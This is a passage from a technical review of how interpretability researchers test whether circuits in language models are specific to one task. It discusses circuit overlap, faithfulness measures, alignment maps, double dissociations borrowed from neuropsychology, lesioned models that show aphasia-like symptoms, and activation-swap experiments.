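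They then tested a core of edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was 0.12 to 0.62 with edge-level scoring and 0.51 to 0.99 with source-level scoring. In the largest model, switching from edge-level to source-level scoring raised accuracy from 0.12 to about 0.97. Anyone who saw only the source-level score would conclude that the shared edges could do the whole task, even though most of the accuracy came from edges outside the core.

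Source-level scoring sometimes gives the lower score. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher faithfulness for the IOI circuit when they ablated edges instead of whole components. They measured logit difference, and some of the extra connections that component ablation leaves intact likely work against the right answer. The remedy in either case is to score a list of edges by ablating edges and a list of heads by ablating heads, on both tasks.

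### More than one faithful circuit

If a search returned the same circuit every time, low overlap between two tasks would be good evidence of different mechanisms. But Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits even when they repeated the search within one frequency band:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
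| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Two searches on the same kind of words agree hardly any better than searches on different kinds, so the 0.366 in the last row is weak evidence that the largest model copies rare and common words in partly different ways. The edges that looked specific to one band also helped with the others. Adding them to the largest model's shared core raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the rest.

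Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both the circuits' edges and what the circuits could do.

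In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that differed as much as possible by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. In GPT-2 they found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either one. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

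Chen and colleagues infer that several mechanisms for IOI coexist in the model's normal operation, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed the first circuit, the model preferred the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The second circuit works when everything else is off, but it wasn't enough to keep the model performing the task when only the first circuit was removed.

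The tiny XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied has a similar problem with interpretations. Its 85 perfect circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each as logic gates. When they tested just two candidate algorithms against the network, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to its neurons with perfect IIA. Networks trained on several functions at once allowed fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling significantly after four functions. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so the count from a one-task network may exaggerate the problem for them.

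A comparison between tasks therefore needs repeated searches within each task, with fresh prompts and different random seeds. The overlap between these repeats gives a realistic upper limit for the overlap between tasks. Keeping only the edges that most runs select removes some of the noise, and running each circuit on the other task shows whether the remaining differences matter. The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP is also a reason to repeat the comparison with a second search method.

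### Circuits that the model does not use

Chen and colleagues' second circuit may be partly a product of the search. Pruning methods try many combinations of units and keep one that scores well. Removing thousands of units also changes the inputs to the remaining units, which may then produce the right answer in a way the intact model never does.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced a case of this in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which people had assembled by hand. They added sentences about Mary to the prompt, so that her name appeared two or three times. A circuit that looks for a repeated name and suppresses it should now fail, because both names are repeated. Instead it did better than the whole model:

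| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ablation itself led the circuit to the right answer. By definition, the circuit's duplicate token and induction heads receive input only from the second "John", so Nainani and colleagues ablated the paths from every other name. This forced the S-inhibition heads to steer attention away from "John", which is always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this effect S2 hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between "John" and the second "Mary".

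If these prompts had served as a control task, the circuit would have seemed to transfer perfectly. A faithfulness well above 1 should prompt a closer look, and so should a head that attends to different words in the circuit and in the intact model. One can also test automatic pruning on a rule the model never learned, such as answering "table" after a man's name and "seven" after a woman's. If pruning finds a small, accurate circuit for that rule, the circuits it finds for real tasks are weak evidence.

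### Flexible alignment maps

Specificity scores based on IIA have a similar weakness. A variable such as "which name is repeated" may not match any one neuron, so researchers often train an alignment map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) defines as a learned bijective function. The map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and can convert them back without loss. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two prompts, converts the result back and runs the rest of the model.

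The simplest learned maps are linear and only rotate or reflect the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that does a task can perfectly match any algorithm for it if the map isn't limited in this way. One assumption is that each layer's activations still determine the whole input. A flexible map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the input and, when mapping back, produce activations that lead to the predicted answer, so the experimenter attributes the map's computation to the network.

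Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on IOI. Their hypothesis had one variable, the order in which the two names recur. A non-linear map gave perfect IIA in Pythia models with random weights. It also gave high IIA in the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task. The 410M model began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, but a large enough non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

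In a specificity test, a mechanism can wrongly look general or specific depending on how the experimenter uses the map. A flexible map trained separately on each task could score highly on both, which would make the mechanism look general. If the experimenter instead trains the map on one task and applies it unchanged to the other, it may fail because it has overfitted to the first task's prompts, and the mechanism would look specific.

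Scoring the same procedure on a model with random weights shows how much of the IIA comes from the map. Linear maps are also a reasonable default for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are more wary of this default because they see growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss a mechanism that used those concepts.

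### A shared answer format

"Is this sentence grammatical?" and "Is 17 more than 12?" require different knowledge, but both end in "yes" or "no". An attention head that helps the model choose between those two words could matter for both questions.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, met this ambiguity when they tested whether heads found with artificial prompts also matter for ordinary language. The artificial prompts contained 200 B's and C's in varying proportions, and they measured how the proportions shifted Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. They picked the eight heads that best accounted for the shift between "yes" and "no". Then they gave the model sixteen short reports on a question such as whether something was open or closed, and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other.

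| Heads ablated | Loss of accuracy on the reports, in points |
|---|---|
| Eight chosen on the reports | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on the B's and C's | 8.2 |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 |

Both tasks involve weighing two kinds of evidence, and both end in "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the shared heads contribute to the weighing or to the answer. Another experiment suggests that the answer words matter. They chose heads using the words "various" and "successful", then kept the artificial evidence the same and changed only the possible answers. Ablating the heads removed 77% of the effect for "yes" and "no" but 38% for "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%.

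Two further tasks would distinguish between the explanations. One should require the same computation but a different form of answer, as when Feldhus and colleagues had models give the same judgement either as a score or as a label. The other should require a different computation but the same form of answer. Heads that only choose between "yes" and "no" would matter for the second task but not the first.

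Tasks with the same answer format don't always share a circuit, though. Three of Li and Subramani's tasks have a letter as the answer, but the neuron circuits for the colour task barely overlapped with those for the two sets of science questions.

### Small denominators

T, the transfer measure, is as unreliable as R when the scores behind it are small. If task B's own circuit scores only 0.05 on B and A's circuit scores 0.04, T is 0.8, the threshold for a strong shared mechanism, although neither circuit can do the task. (Kisako and colleagues' fixed circuit size caused a milder version of this, by leaving the calculation circuit too small for its own task.)

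Using zero ablation in Pythia-410M, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the edges specific to one band raised accuracy by 0.001 on that band and by 0.002 on the others. The transfer ratio would be 200%, although both changes are too small to mean anything. The researchers leave the ratio undefined when the gain on the original band is below 0.01.

A faithfulness score can also rise because the full model gets worse. In Nainani and colleagues' results, the circuit's logit difference was almost the same with three mentions of Mary as with one, but faithfulness nearly tripled because the full model's logit difference fell by about two-thirds.

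Measured faithfulness also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. On a few prompts, GPT-2 barely prefers the right name, and dividing by that tiny preference gave Miller and colleagues faithfulness values in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging each score before dividing keeps those few prompts from dominating the result.

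As safeguards, Li and colleagues subtract the score of random heads from both the numerator and the denominator, and they calculate a ratio only if the heads chosen on the target task beat random heads by more than 0.05. In GPT-2, 9 of 12 conditions passed their checks. The other three provide no evidence about transfer, so an average over the nine should be reported with the number of conditions that passed and the total.

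### When do two sets of prompts count as one task?

All these tests assume that the experimenter knows where one task ends and another begins. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this assumption with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants differed in sentence structure, the number of people or objects, or the kind of words. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and ran it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table gives the results for 136 pairs in three models.

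| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. If we count these as two tasks, R is 3.4 and the circuit passes C3, but if we count them as one task, the circuit explains only part of it.

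One-way transfer, by far the most common result, is hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may overlap. A difference in circuit size can also make transfer asymmetric. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for rarer words were larger than those for common words. The larger circuits reached 92% accuracy on common words, while the smaller ones reached 72% on rarer words. Size can't explain the asymmetry between the variants in the table, because all of those circuits kept the top 5% of edges.

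Edge overlap is also not enough to tell whether a circuit is general or specific. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer.

Some variants reuse nearly all of the original circuit. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for their prompts with extra mentions of Mary, they found all the original heads again. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% for two mentions and 85% for three, and the differences were additional edges from the extra names.

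"Unrelated task" therefore has no fixed meaning. A researcher can define it for a particular experiment by first measuring how much a circuit's score varies across versions of its own task. A control score of 0.27 is good evidence of specificity if the circuit scores above 0.8 on every version of its own task, but not if it also scores 0.27 on some of them.

The opposite mistake is to treat two mechanisms as one because their prompts are in the same dataset. The mixed-task circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* would look general to anyone who didn't know how the researchers had built the datasets.

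To detect such mixtures, the researchers grouped prompts by which edges mattered for each one, then found a circuit for each group. They tested this on the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had transferred to the other. The grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four. Random groups of prompts showed a boundary in two of the seven, so this kind of grouping needs a random split as a control.

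## Does a task-specific effect prove a task-specific mechanism?

A correct account of a mechanism can fail C3 because other tasks reuse the mechanism, or because of how the researcher measured it. A separate question is whether a unit that matters for one task and not for others is a mechanism for that task. According to Mechanistic Validity, a double dissociation shows that two circuits are functionally distinct, that neither is just a general bottleneck, and that each is specifically associated with its own task. Neuropsychologists have argued about this inference for decades, partly by testing it on artificial systems whose workings they already knew.

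### A transistor for Donkey Kong

One such system is the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, nearly unchanged, in Atari's games console. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors up to the adders and registers they form. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of it with methods neuroscientists use on brains. In one experiment, they disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

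Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385, or 11% of the total, stopped one or two games. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would pass any specificity test based on ablation, because removing it eliminates all performance on one task and doesn't affect the others.

But no transistor in the processor is dedicated to Donkey Kong. Each game loads a different program into memory, and the processor carries out its instructions. The transistors implement simple functions such as adding two bits. If only one of the three games needs a particular function to start, the transistors for that function will look specific to that game. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would hold for other games.

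The usual form of C3 would reject a single transistor, because one transistor can't run a game alone and so its faithfulness would be zero. But a larger set could pass. The set of all transistors whose loss stops Donkey Kong contains the 1,560 that all three games need and at most 385 others, so at least 80% of it is common to all the games. If this set, together with any transistors that back one another up, can run Donkey Kong but lacks even one transistor that Space Invaders needs, it will score perfectly on Donkey Kong and zero on Space Invaders, the control.

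Chater makes the same argument about minds in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* Two tasks could share almost all of their machinery, with each using just one tiny component that the other doesn't. Damage to those two components would produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though both foods go through the same digestive system.

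Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. Games use many operations at once, and so do most of the tasks that researchers use to find circuits. Damage can give misleading results even in a system made of separate modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically won't reveal a system's modules.

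The processor is an extreme case, since its designers meant it to run any program. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain is far more functionally specialised. Some of a language model's weights may also serve only one kind of task, so the example shows that the inference can fail but not how often it does.

### Opposite deficits from one network

Some people with brain damage read concrete words better than abstract ones, and others do the reverse. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes one patient who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract words, and another who could read 36% and 55%. Separate brain modules for the two kinds of word would explain this, but the psychologist David Plaut argued in 1995 that the pattern doesn't prove such modules exist, because damage to a network without them could produce it too.

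Plaut and Shallice had built the network two years earlier and trained it to read 40 words. It turned a word's letters into a pattern of meaning across 98 units, and then turned the meaning into sound. Two sets of connections produced the meaning. A direct pathway ran from the letters through a hidden layer to the meaning units. A clean-up loop ran from the meaning units to ten further units and back, and moved a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Every word used both, but the loop helped concrete words more because they had more features of meaning, while abstract words relied more on the direct pathway.

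The table gives the average share of words that the network still read correctly after random damage.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% of those from letters to the hidden layer | 88.6% | 69.0% |
| 20% of those from letters to the hidden layer | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from letters to the hidden layer | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 70% of those from meaning to the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

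Damage to the direct pathway is worse for abstract words, and severe damage to the clean-up loop is worse for concrete words. Removing 20% of the letter connections reduces the network's performance 1.6 times as much on abstract words as on concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections reduces it 1.25 times as much on concrete words as on abstract ones. Both ratios are above 1, the threshold for passing I3, so each pathway would count as specific to one kind of word even though both kinds use both pathways.

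Neither ratio reaches 2, but the first depends heavily on the amount of damage. It is 2.7 when 5% of the letter connections are missing and 1.1 when 70% are. C3 requires the same strength of intervention on both tasks but doesn't specify what that strength should be. A complete ablation can hide a difference that a mild one would reveal, so a researcher should report the ratio at several strengths.

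These averages also hide a lot of variation. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, point out that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that maps the sound of a word directly to its meaning. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed 10–80% of the connections at random. At every level of damage to the connections from sound to meaning, some copies did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed only concrete words, which they interpret as a partial division of labour. So the same amount of damage to the same pathway can look specific to either kind of word.

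In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) explain double dissociations as the tails of a bell curve. If you damage enough copies of a network, a few will by chance do unusually well on one task and badly on the other, and a few will do the opposite. Interpretability researchers face the same risk if they ablate many candidate circuits and report the most selective one. They can guard against it by choosing the circuit on one set of prompts, measuring its specificity on another, and reporting how selective the other candidates were.

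Bullinaria's main reply is that many of these networks are too small. In a small network, one neuron can have such a large effect that it acts as a module. Bullinaria and Chater found that double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were always lost before regular ones. Avoiding this artefact took tens or hundreds of times more hidden units than the task required. Language models are much larger, but a particular behaviour can still depend on a small number of units. He, Wu and colleagues found one training run in which a single attention head was enough to carry the IOI answer.

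Bullinaria disputes whether the two damaged pathways should count as modules, but not Plaut's result. The disagreement is partly about what "module" means. The pathways are real parts of the network with different roles, and the only mistake would be to call them the abstract-word circuit and the concrete-word circuit.

### What a double dissociation can rule out

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) raise the more general objection in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, arguing that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They also object that the usual reasoning assumes selective influence, roughly the idea that each variable (such as an injury) affects one process and each process affects one task. They say that most psychologists would have rejected that assumption by 1988.

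To see how one process can produce a crossed pattern, write the scores on two tasks as functions of the same quantity p:

t₁ = g₁(p)

t₂ = g₂(p)

If raising p helps with the first task and harms the second, then a high p and a low p will give opposite results. Something similar could happen with GPT-2 Small's copy-suppression head. Because the head discourages copying, weakening it might help on a task whose answer repeats an earlier word and hurt on one where repetition is a mistake. Intervening on this one head at two different strengths could then look like damaging two mechanisms.

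Shallice rules this case out by assuming that damage never improves performance. Even then, Davies explains in *Double Dissociation*, a careless definition allows damage to a single process to count as a double dissociation. Suppose performance on task X withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task Y declines steadily. A patient with mild damage will do better on X than on Y, and a patient with severe damage will do better on Y than on X, although both have damage to the same system. Shallice's remedy is to require that the first patient do better than the second on X and worse on Y. Plaut's network meets this stricter requirement too. On concrete words, the version with 20% of its letter connections missing does better than the version with a damaged clean-up loop (52.7% to 28.4%), but on abstract words it does worse (25.4% to 42.7%).

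Dunn and Kirsner proposed a different test, called reversed association. It needs at least three conditions. Between one pair of conditions the two scores must rise or fall together, and between another pair one score must rise while the other falls. Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* why a single process can't produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as p increases. The two scores would then either always move together or always move in opposite directions.

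Plaut's network shows a reversed association if we include the intact version. Damaging either pathway lowers both scores, but each damaged version scores higher than the other on one kind of word. We can correctly infer from this that at least two processes contribute to reading, but not that each process serves only one kind of word. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association is compatible with both tasks using both processes.

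They also correct Dunn and Kirsner, who had claimed that the processes must be independent of each other. Suppose the first task's score is p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If the second task's score rises with p₁, the result is a reversed association, even though p₁ alone determines both scores.

A dissociation matrix with the intact model as its baseline can provide the same kind of evidence. If two ablations harm both tasks but each harms a different one more, a single general bottleneck is a poor explanation. Mechanistic Validity is therefore right that a crossed pattern counts against such a bottleneck, but the pattern doesn't show that either circuit is specific to one task.

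Davies defends double dissociation as evidence that can favour one theory over another without proving it. On this view neuropsychologists look for the best explanation of their data, as other scientists do, and never had a rule for deducing modules from patients. In the 1960s the leading theory of memory held that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. The theory fitted a patient, HM, who could repeat a string of digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. But another patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits, learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard of KF, he said that such a case was "theoretically impossible". KF was strong evidence for a second route into long-term memory because the existing theory had ruled out such a case.

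Shallice also acknowledged that a double dissociation does not always imply separate modules. For example, two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, but nobody concludes that cells for neighbouring parts of the field belong to different modules. Even so, Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected the effects of damage to still reveal something about networks without sharp internal boundaries, and supported this with models of spelling.

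For circuits, a specificity score is most useful when someone has proposed a rival account that predicts a different score. A double dissociation between IOI and greater-than is strong evidence against the claim that the two tasks depend on exactly the same heads, but hardly any evidence against the claim that they share most of their heads and each has a few of its own.

Chater raises another difficulty that applies directly to transformers. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. A right-handed person with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write properly. With injured legs, the person can write while sitting down but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises entirely because the person can compensate for each injury in only one of the tasks.

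GPT-2 Small's backup name movers compensate in the same way on IOI. Suppose a second task used the regular name movers but had no backups for them. Ablating the regular name movers would ruin the second task and barely affect IOI, so they would look specific to the second task even though the model normally uses them for both. Mechanistic Validity contrasts ablation, which gives a network no chance to recalibrate, with lesions in biological systems that supposedly can't adapt. Both sides of that contrast are doubtful, because GPT-2's backup heads respond within a single pass and, as Jonas and Kording note, brain regions can take over for damaged ones.

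### What a part does and what it is for

In all these examples, a part does one thing but contributes to several tasks. In 2010, the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson built a theory of the brain around this idea and called it neural reuse. According to the theory, evolution and learning keep putting existing brain regions to new uses, and the regions usually keep their old uses too. On this view, a new ability such as reading depends less on new regions than on new combinations of old ones.

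Anderson's main evidence came from brain imaging. Nearly 1,500 experiments covered eleven kinds of task, such as language, memory, attention and movement, and a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven. Broca's area, which textbooks associate with speech, was also active when people prepared movements or recognised other people's actions.

If a brain region is active in nine kinds of task, a list of those tasks is a poor description of what it does. In 2007 the philosopher Vincent Bergeron distinguished a region's working, the operation it performs, from its role, the larger ability to which that operation contributes. Cathy Price and Karl Friston had made a related argument in 2005, that a region's label should explain its activity across all the tasks that engage it. One region on the underside of the left hemisphere had become known as the visual word form area because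 it is active when people read. It is also active when people name pictures and when blind people read Braille. Price and Friston therefore preferred a more general label that described the region as linking sensory input to a response.

The same distinction applies to the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues studied. Their operation is to carry information between positions, and their uses include IOI, Colored Objects and naming capitals. A specificity test shows only which of the tested tasks use a component. It can't identify the component's operation, because an operation that could serve many tasks may be used in only one, as with each duplicate adder in Csordás and colleagues' network.

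A label can also be too general. "Moves information between positions" is true of almost every attention head. A description of an operation is informative only if it predicts what the head will attend to and how the output will change.

Anderson's critics reply that the brain does contain highly selective regions, and that imaging studies can miss them by averaging over people. The location of each region varies from person to person, so an average blurs neighbouring regions together. In 2011 Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher avoided this by first locating the language regions in each person. Those regions responded strongly to sentences but little or not at all to arithmetic, music or tests of working memory. Later work found that Broca's area contains a language-selective patch right beside one that is active in many demanding tasks.

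This is a good reason to think that some of the overlap Anderson reported comes from coarse measurement. (Whole components and single neurons differ in a similar way in language models.) It is a weaker objection to reuse itself, because a region selective for language still serves every task that involves language. Similarly, the neurons for one language task in Han and colleagues' experiments also mattered for the others.

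### Language models with artificial aphasia

Several groups have recently applied the methods of neuropsychology to language models, damaging the models and comparing the results with aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, but understand language relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

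Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts version. They trained copies of each model on transcripts from patients with one of two types of aphasia, and ranked the experts or neurons by how much they contributed to that training. They then disabled the top-ranked units in the original models and gave those models a text version of a clinical test. Disabling these units produced a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than disabling the same number of random units. The link between symptoms and units was clearer in the mixture-of-experts model, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the way such models route text to experts may partly explain this.

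*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct search for selective deficits. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three classes of aphasic speech and machine gibberish. They then asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and disabled attention heads until the classifier judged the answer more likely than not to show the target type of aphasia. Finally, they restored every head that wasn't needed for that result. The method worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, including 11 of 14 for Broca's aphasia and 13 of 14 for Wernicke's. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers.

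Yet the sets of heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably, and the researchers describe the models as "densely entangled". Distinct symptoms therefore didn't require distinct circuits, which fits Plaut's argument. The success rate is also weaker evidence of organisation than it looks, because the search continued until it found heads with the desired effect. The effects of removing heads generalised less well to other tasks than the effects of adding a direction to the model's activations. The researchers use the types of aphasia to classify failures and don't assume that any set of heads corresponds to a brain region.

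In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, without aiming for any particular deficit. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero and had another language model check 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. Damage to MLP blocks produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and damage to attention did so in 56.8%. MLP damage more often made text vague, repetitive or irrelevant, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and the forms of words. Damage to early layers disproportionately affected grammar and meaning.

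These differences were consistent across model families but small. Responses with unclear meaning, for example, were only 2.2 percentage points more common than average after MLP damage. The mixtures of symptoms were mostly unlike those of human patients, although some kinds of damage resembled one type of aphasia more than another. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so a test that damages one part at a time can miss functions that larger models spread over several layers.

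Roll and colleagues treat their results as a "controlled stress test" rather than a guide to what each part normally does, because damaging a model can put it into states unlike those that occurred in training.

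## Which tests distinguish a shared subroutine from a general bottleneck?

To find out whether two tasks need a component for the same reason, researchers can copy its activation from one task into the other, or change one variable it carries and check the others. They can also compare an intervention with a control that lacks only that variable, or measure how well a proposed role accounts for the component's behaviour on ordinary text.

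### Swapping activations between tasks

The clearest successful swaps so far are those Feucht and colleagues made between plain sums and questions about months. Their search procedure can't have learned this transfer, because they trained it on each task separately and never on swaps between tasks.

Ablation can also be informative if it causes a specific kind of error. Two of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in all the tasks track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers zeroed just these two on month questions, probability shifted from the right month to neighbouring months, whose numbers have the wrong parity. This shift is better evidence of a role than the drop in addition accuracy from 95% to 24% when all 28 were zeroed.

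*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for swaps between grammatical constructions. The researchers learn one direction from several constructions and test it on another that they left out. If a is that direction (a vector of length 1), b the activation in the base sentence and s the activation in the source sentence, the swap is

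b′ = b + (a·s − a·b)a

Only the value along a changes. If the swap still works on the omitted construction, overfitting is a poor explanation for its success.

### Matched and mismatched donors

In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) tested whether circuits with few neurons in common could still use each other's activations. The tasks involved moving one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as the weekdays, months, alphabet or notes of the musical scale. Qwen2.5-7B qualified on seven of nine tasks. For each of the seven, they found a small set of MLP neurons in one layer that preserved at least 80% of what that layer's neurons added to the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. The median overlap between the sets for any two tasks was only 0.122.

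To test transfer from months to weekdays, they ran a weekday question and zeroed the month circuit's neurons at the final token. They then filled those neurons with their activations from a month question with the same step, starting from a month about as far through the year as the given day is through the week. They measured the repair as

restoration = (M(patched) − M(ablated)) / (M(full) − M(ablated))

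where M is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. If M is 5 in the intact model, 3 after zeroing and 4 after patching, restoration is 0.5. It is negative if the donor does more harm than the zeros.

The three controls for these matched donors were a donor from the opposite side of the same cycle, a donor with a different step, and a random set of neurons with the same size and typical activation. Averaged over 42 pairs of tasks, restoration with matched donors was 0.252 higher than the mean of the three controls (95% interval 0.162 to 0.349). It was 0.651 higher than with the wrong-step donor alone. Activations for moving one step forward through the months therefore substituted far better in the weekday task than activations for moving two steps back.

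The same two figures imply that the other controls did nearly as well as the matched donors. Since 0.252 is the average of three differences, they add up to about 0.756. The wrong-step donor accounts for 0.651, so the other two differences average only about 0.05. If the neurons carry the step but not the starting point, a donor from the opposite side of the cycle should work almost as well, but this wouldn't explain a similar result for random neurons. Alternatively, wrong-step donors may have pushed the model towards wrong answers, in which case much of the 0.651 measures harm rather than repair. Separate restoration scores for each kind of donor would settle this.

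The wrong-step control was also narrow. Desai and Pendharkar used the first available alternative in a fixed order that began with two steps back, so for three of the four steps, the mismatch was usually two steps back. Having the right step mattered for transfer, but when they tried to predict the strength of transfer from how similarly two circuits moved points around their fitted circles, the correlation was close to zero (0.031).

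The low overlap doesn't mean the tasks used separate neurons. Desai and Pendharkar counted an example only if zeroing the donor circuit's neurons affected the target task, so the target task must have depended on some of them. The search kept the smallest sufficient set for each task and may have left out neurons that both tasks used. Only three of the seven circuits still preserved 80% on new prompt wordings, and Llama-3.1-8B gave too few valid comparisons for the main analysis.

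### Swaps that carry too much

A swap can also raise the predicted answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the subroutine. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) searched three language models for attention heads that were needed for one kind of problem but not for others. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on questions about adding and subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of question. The ratio between these drops, 3.9, would exceed the strictest threshold in Mechanistic Validity.

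The leading head also passed two further tests. A probe could read task information from its activations, and restoring its normal activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied its activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But an activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was passing on something broader about the prompt than addition. The head is in the model's first layer, where one would expect general processing.

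Quirke reports testing eight heads or groups of heads in this way, and none transferred a specific computation. In some cases the swap had almost no effect, and in others a control had about as large an effect as the swap.

Such failures are hard to interpret because the target prompt requests a different operation, and later layers may still read that instruction. Quirke checked this with a vector already known to signal which task Qwen should do. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. A real shared variable could fail in the same way. Desai and Pendharkar's repairs avoid this conflict because a matched donor carries the same step that the target prompt requests. But this also makes their test easier to pass, since the rest of the model may already hold the right step.

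Restoring neurons from the task's own prompts is a weaker test than a swap. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports restoring 2,000 neurons found for one of six instruction-following tasks and testing all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the original task, although the work was split between heads and neurons in a similar way across tasks. Tasks can have the same general layout without using the same parts, so a common layout isn't evidence of a shared subroutine.

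### Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone

If two mechanisms merely occupy the same component, we should be able to change one without changing the other. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this using facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher claims that certain directions in the activations at a city's name carry its continent. The researcher copies the values along those directions from "Tokyo is a large city" into two prompts about Paris. If the claim is right, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

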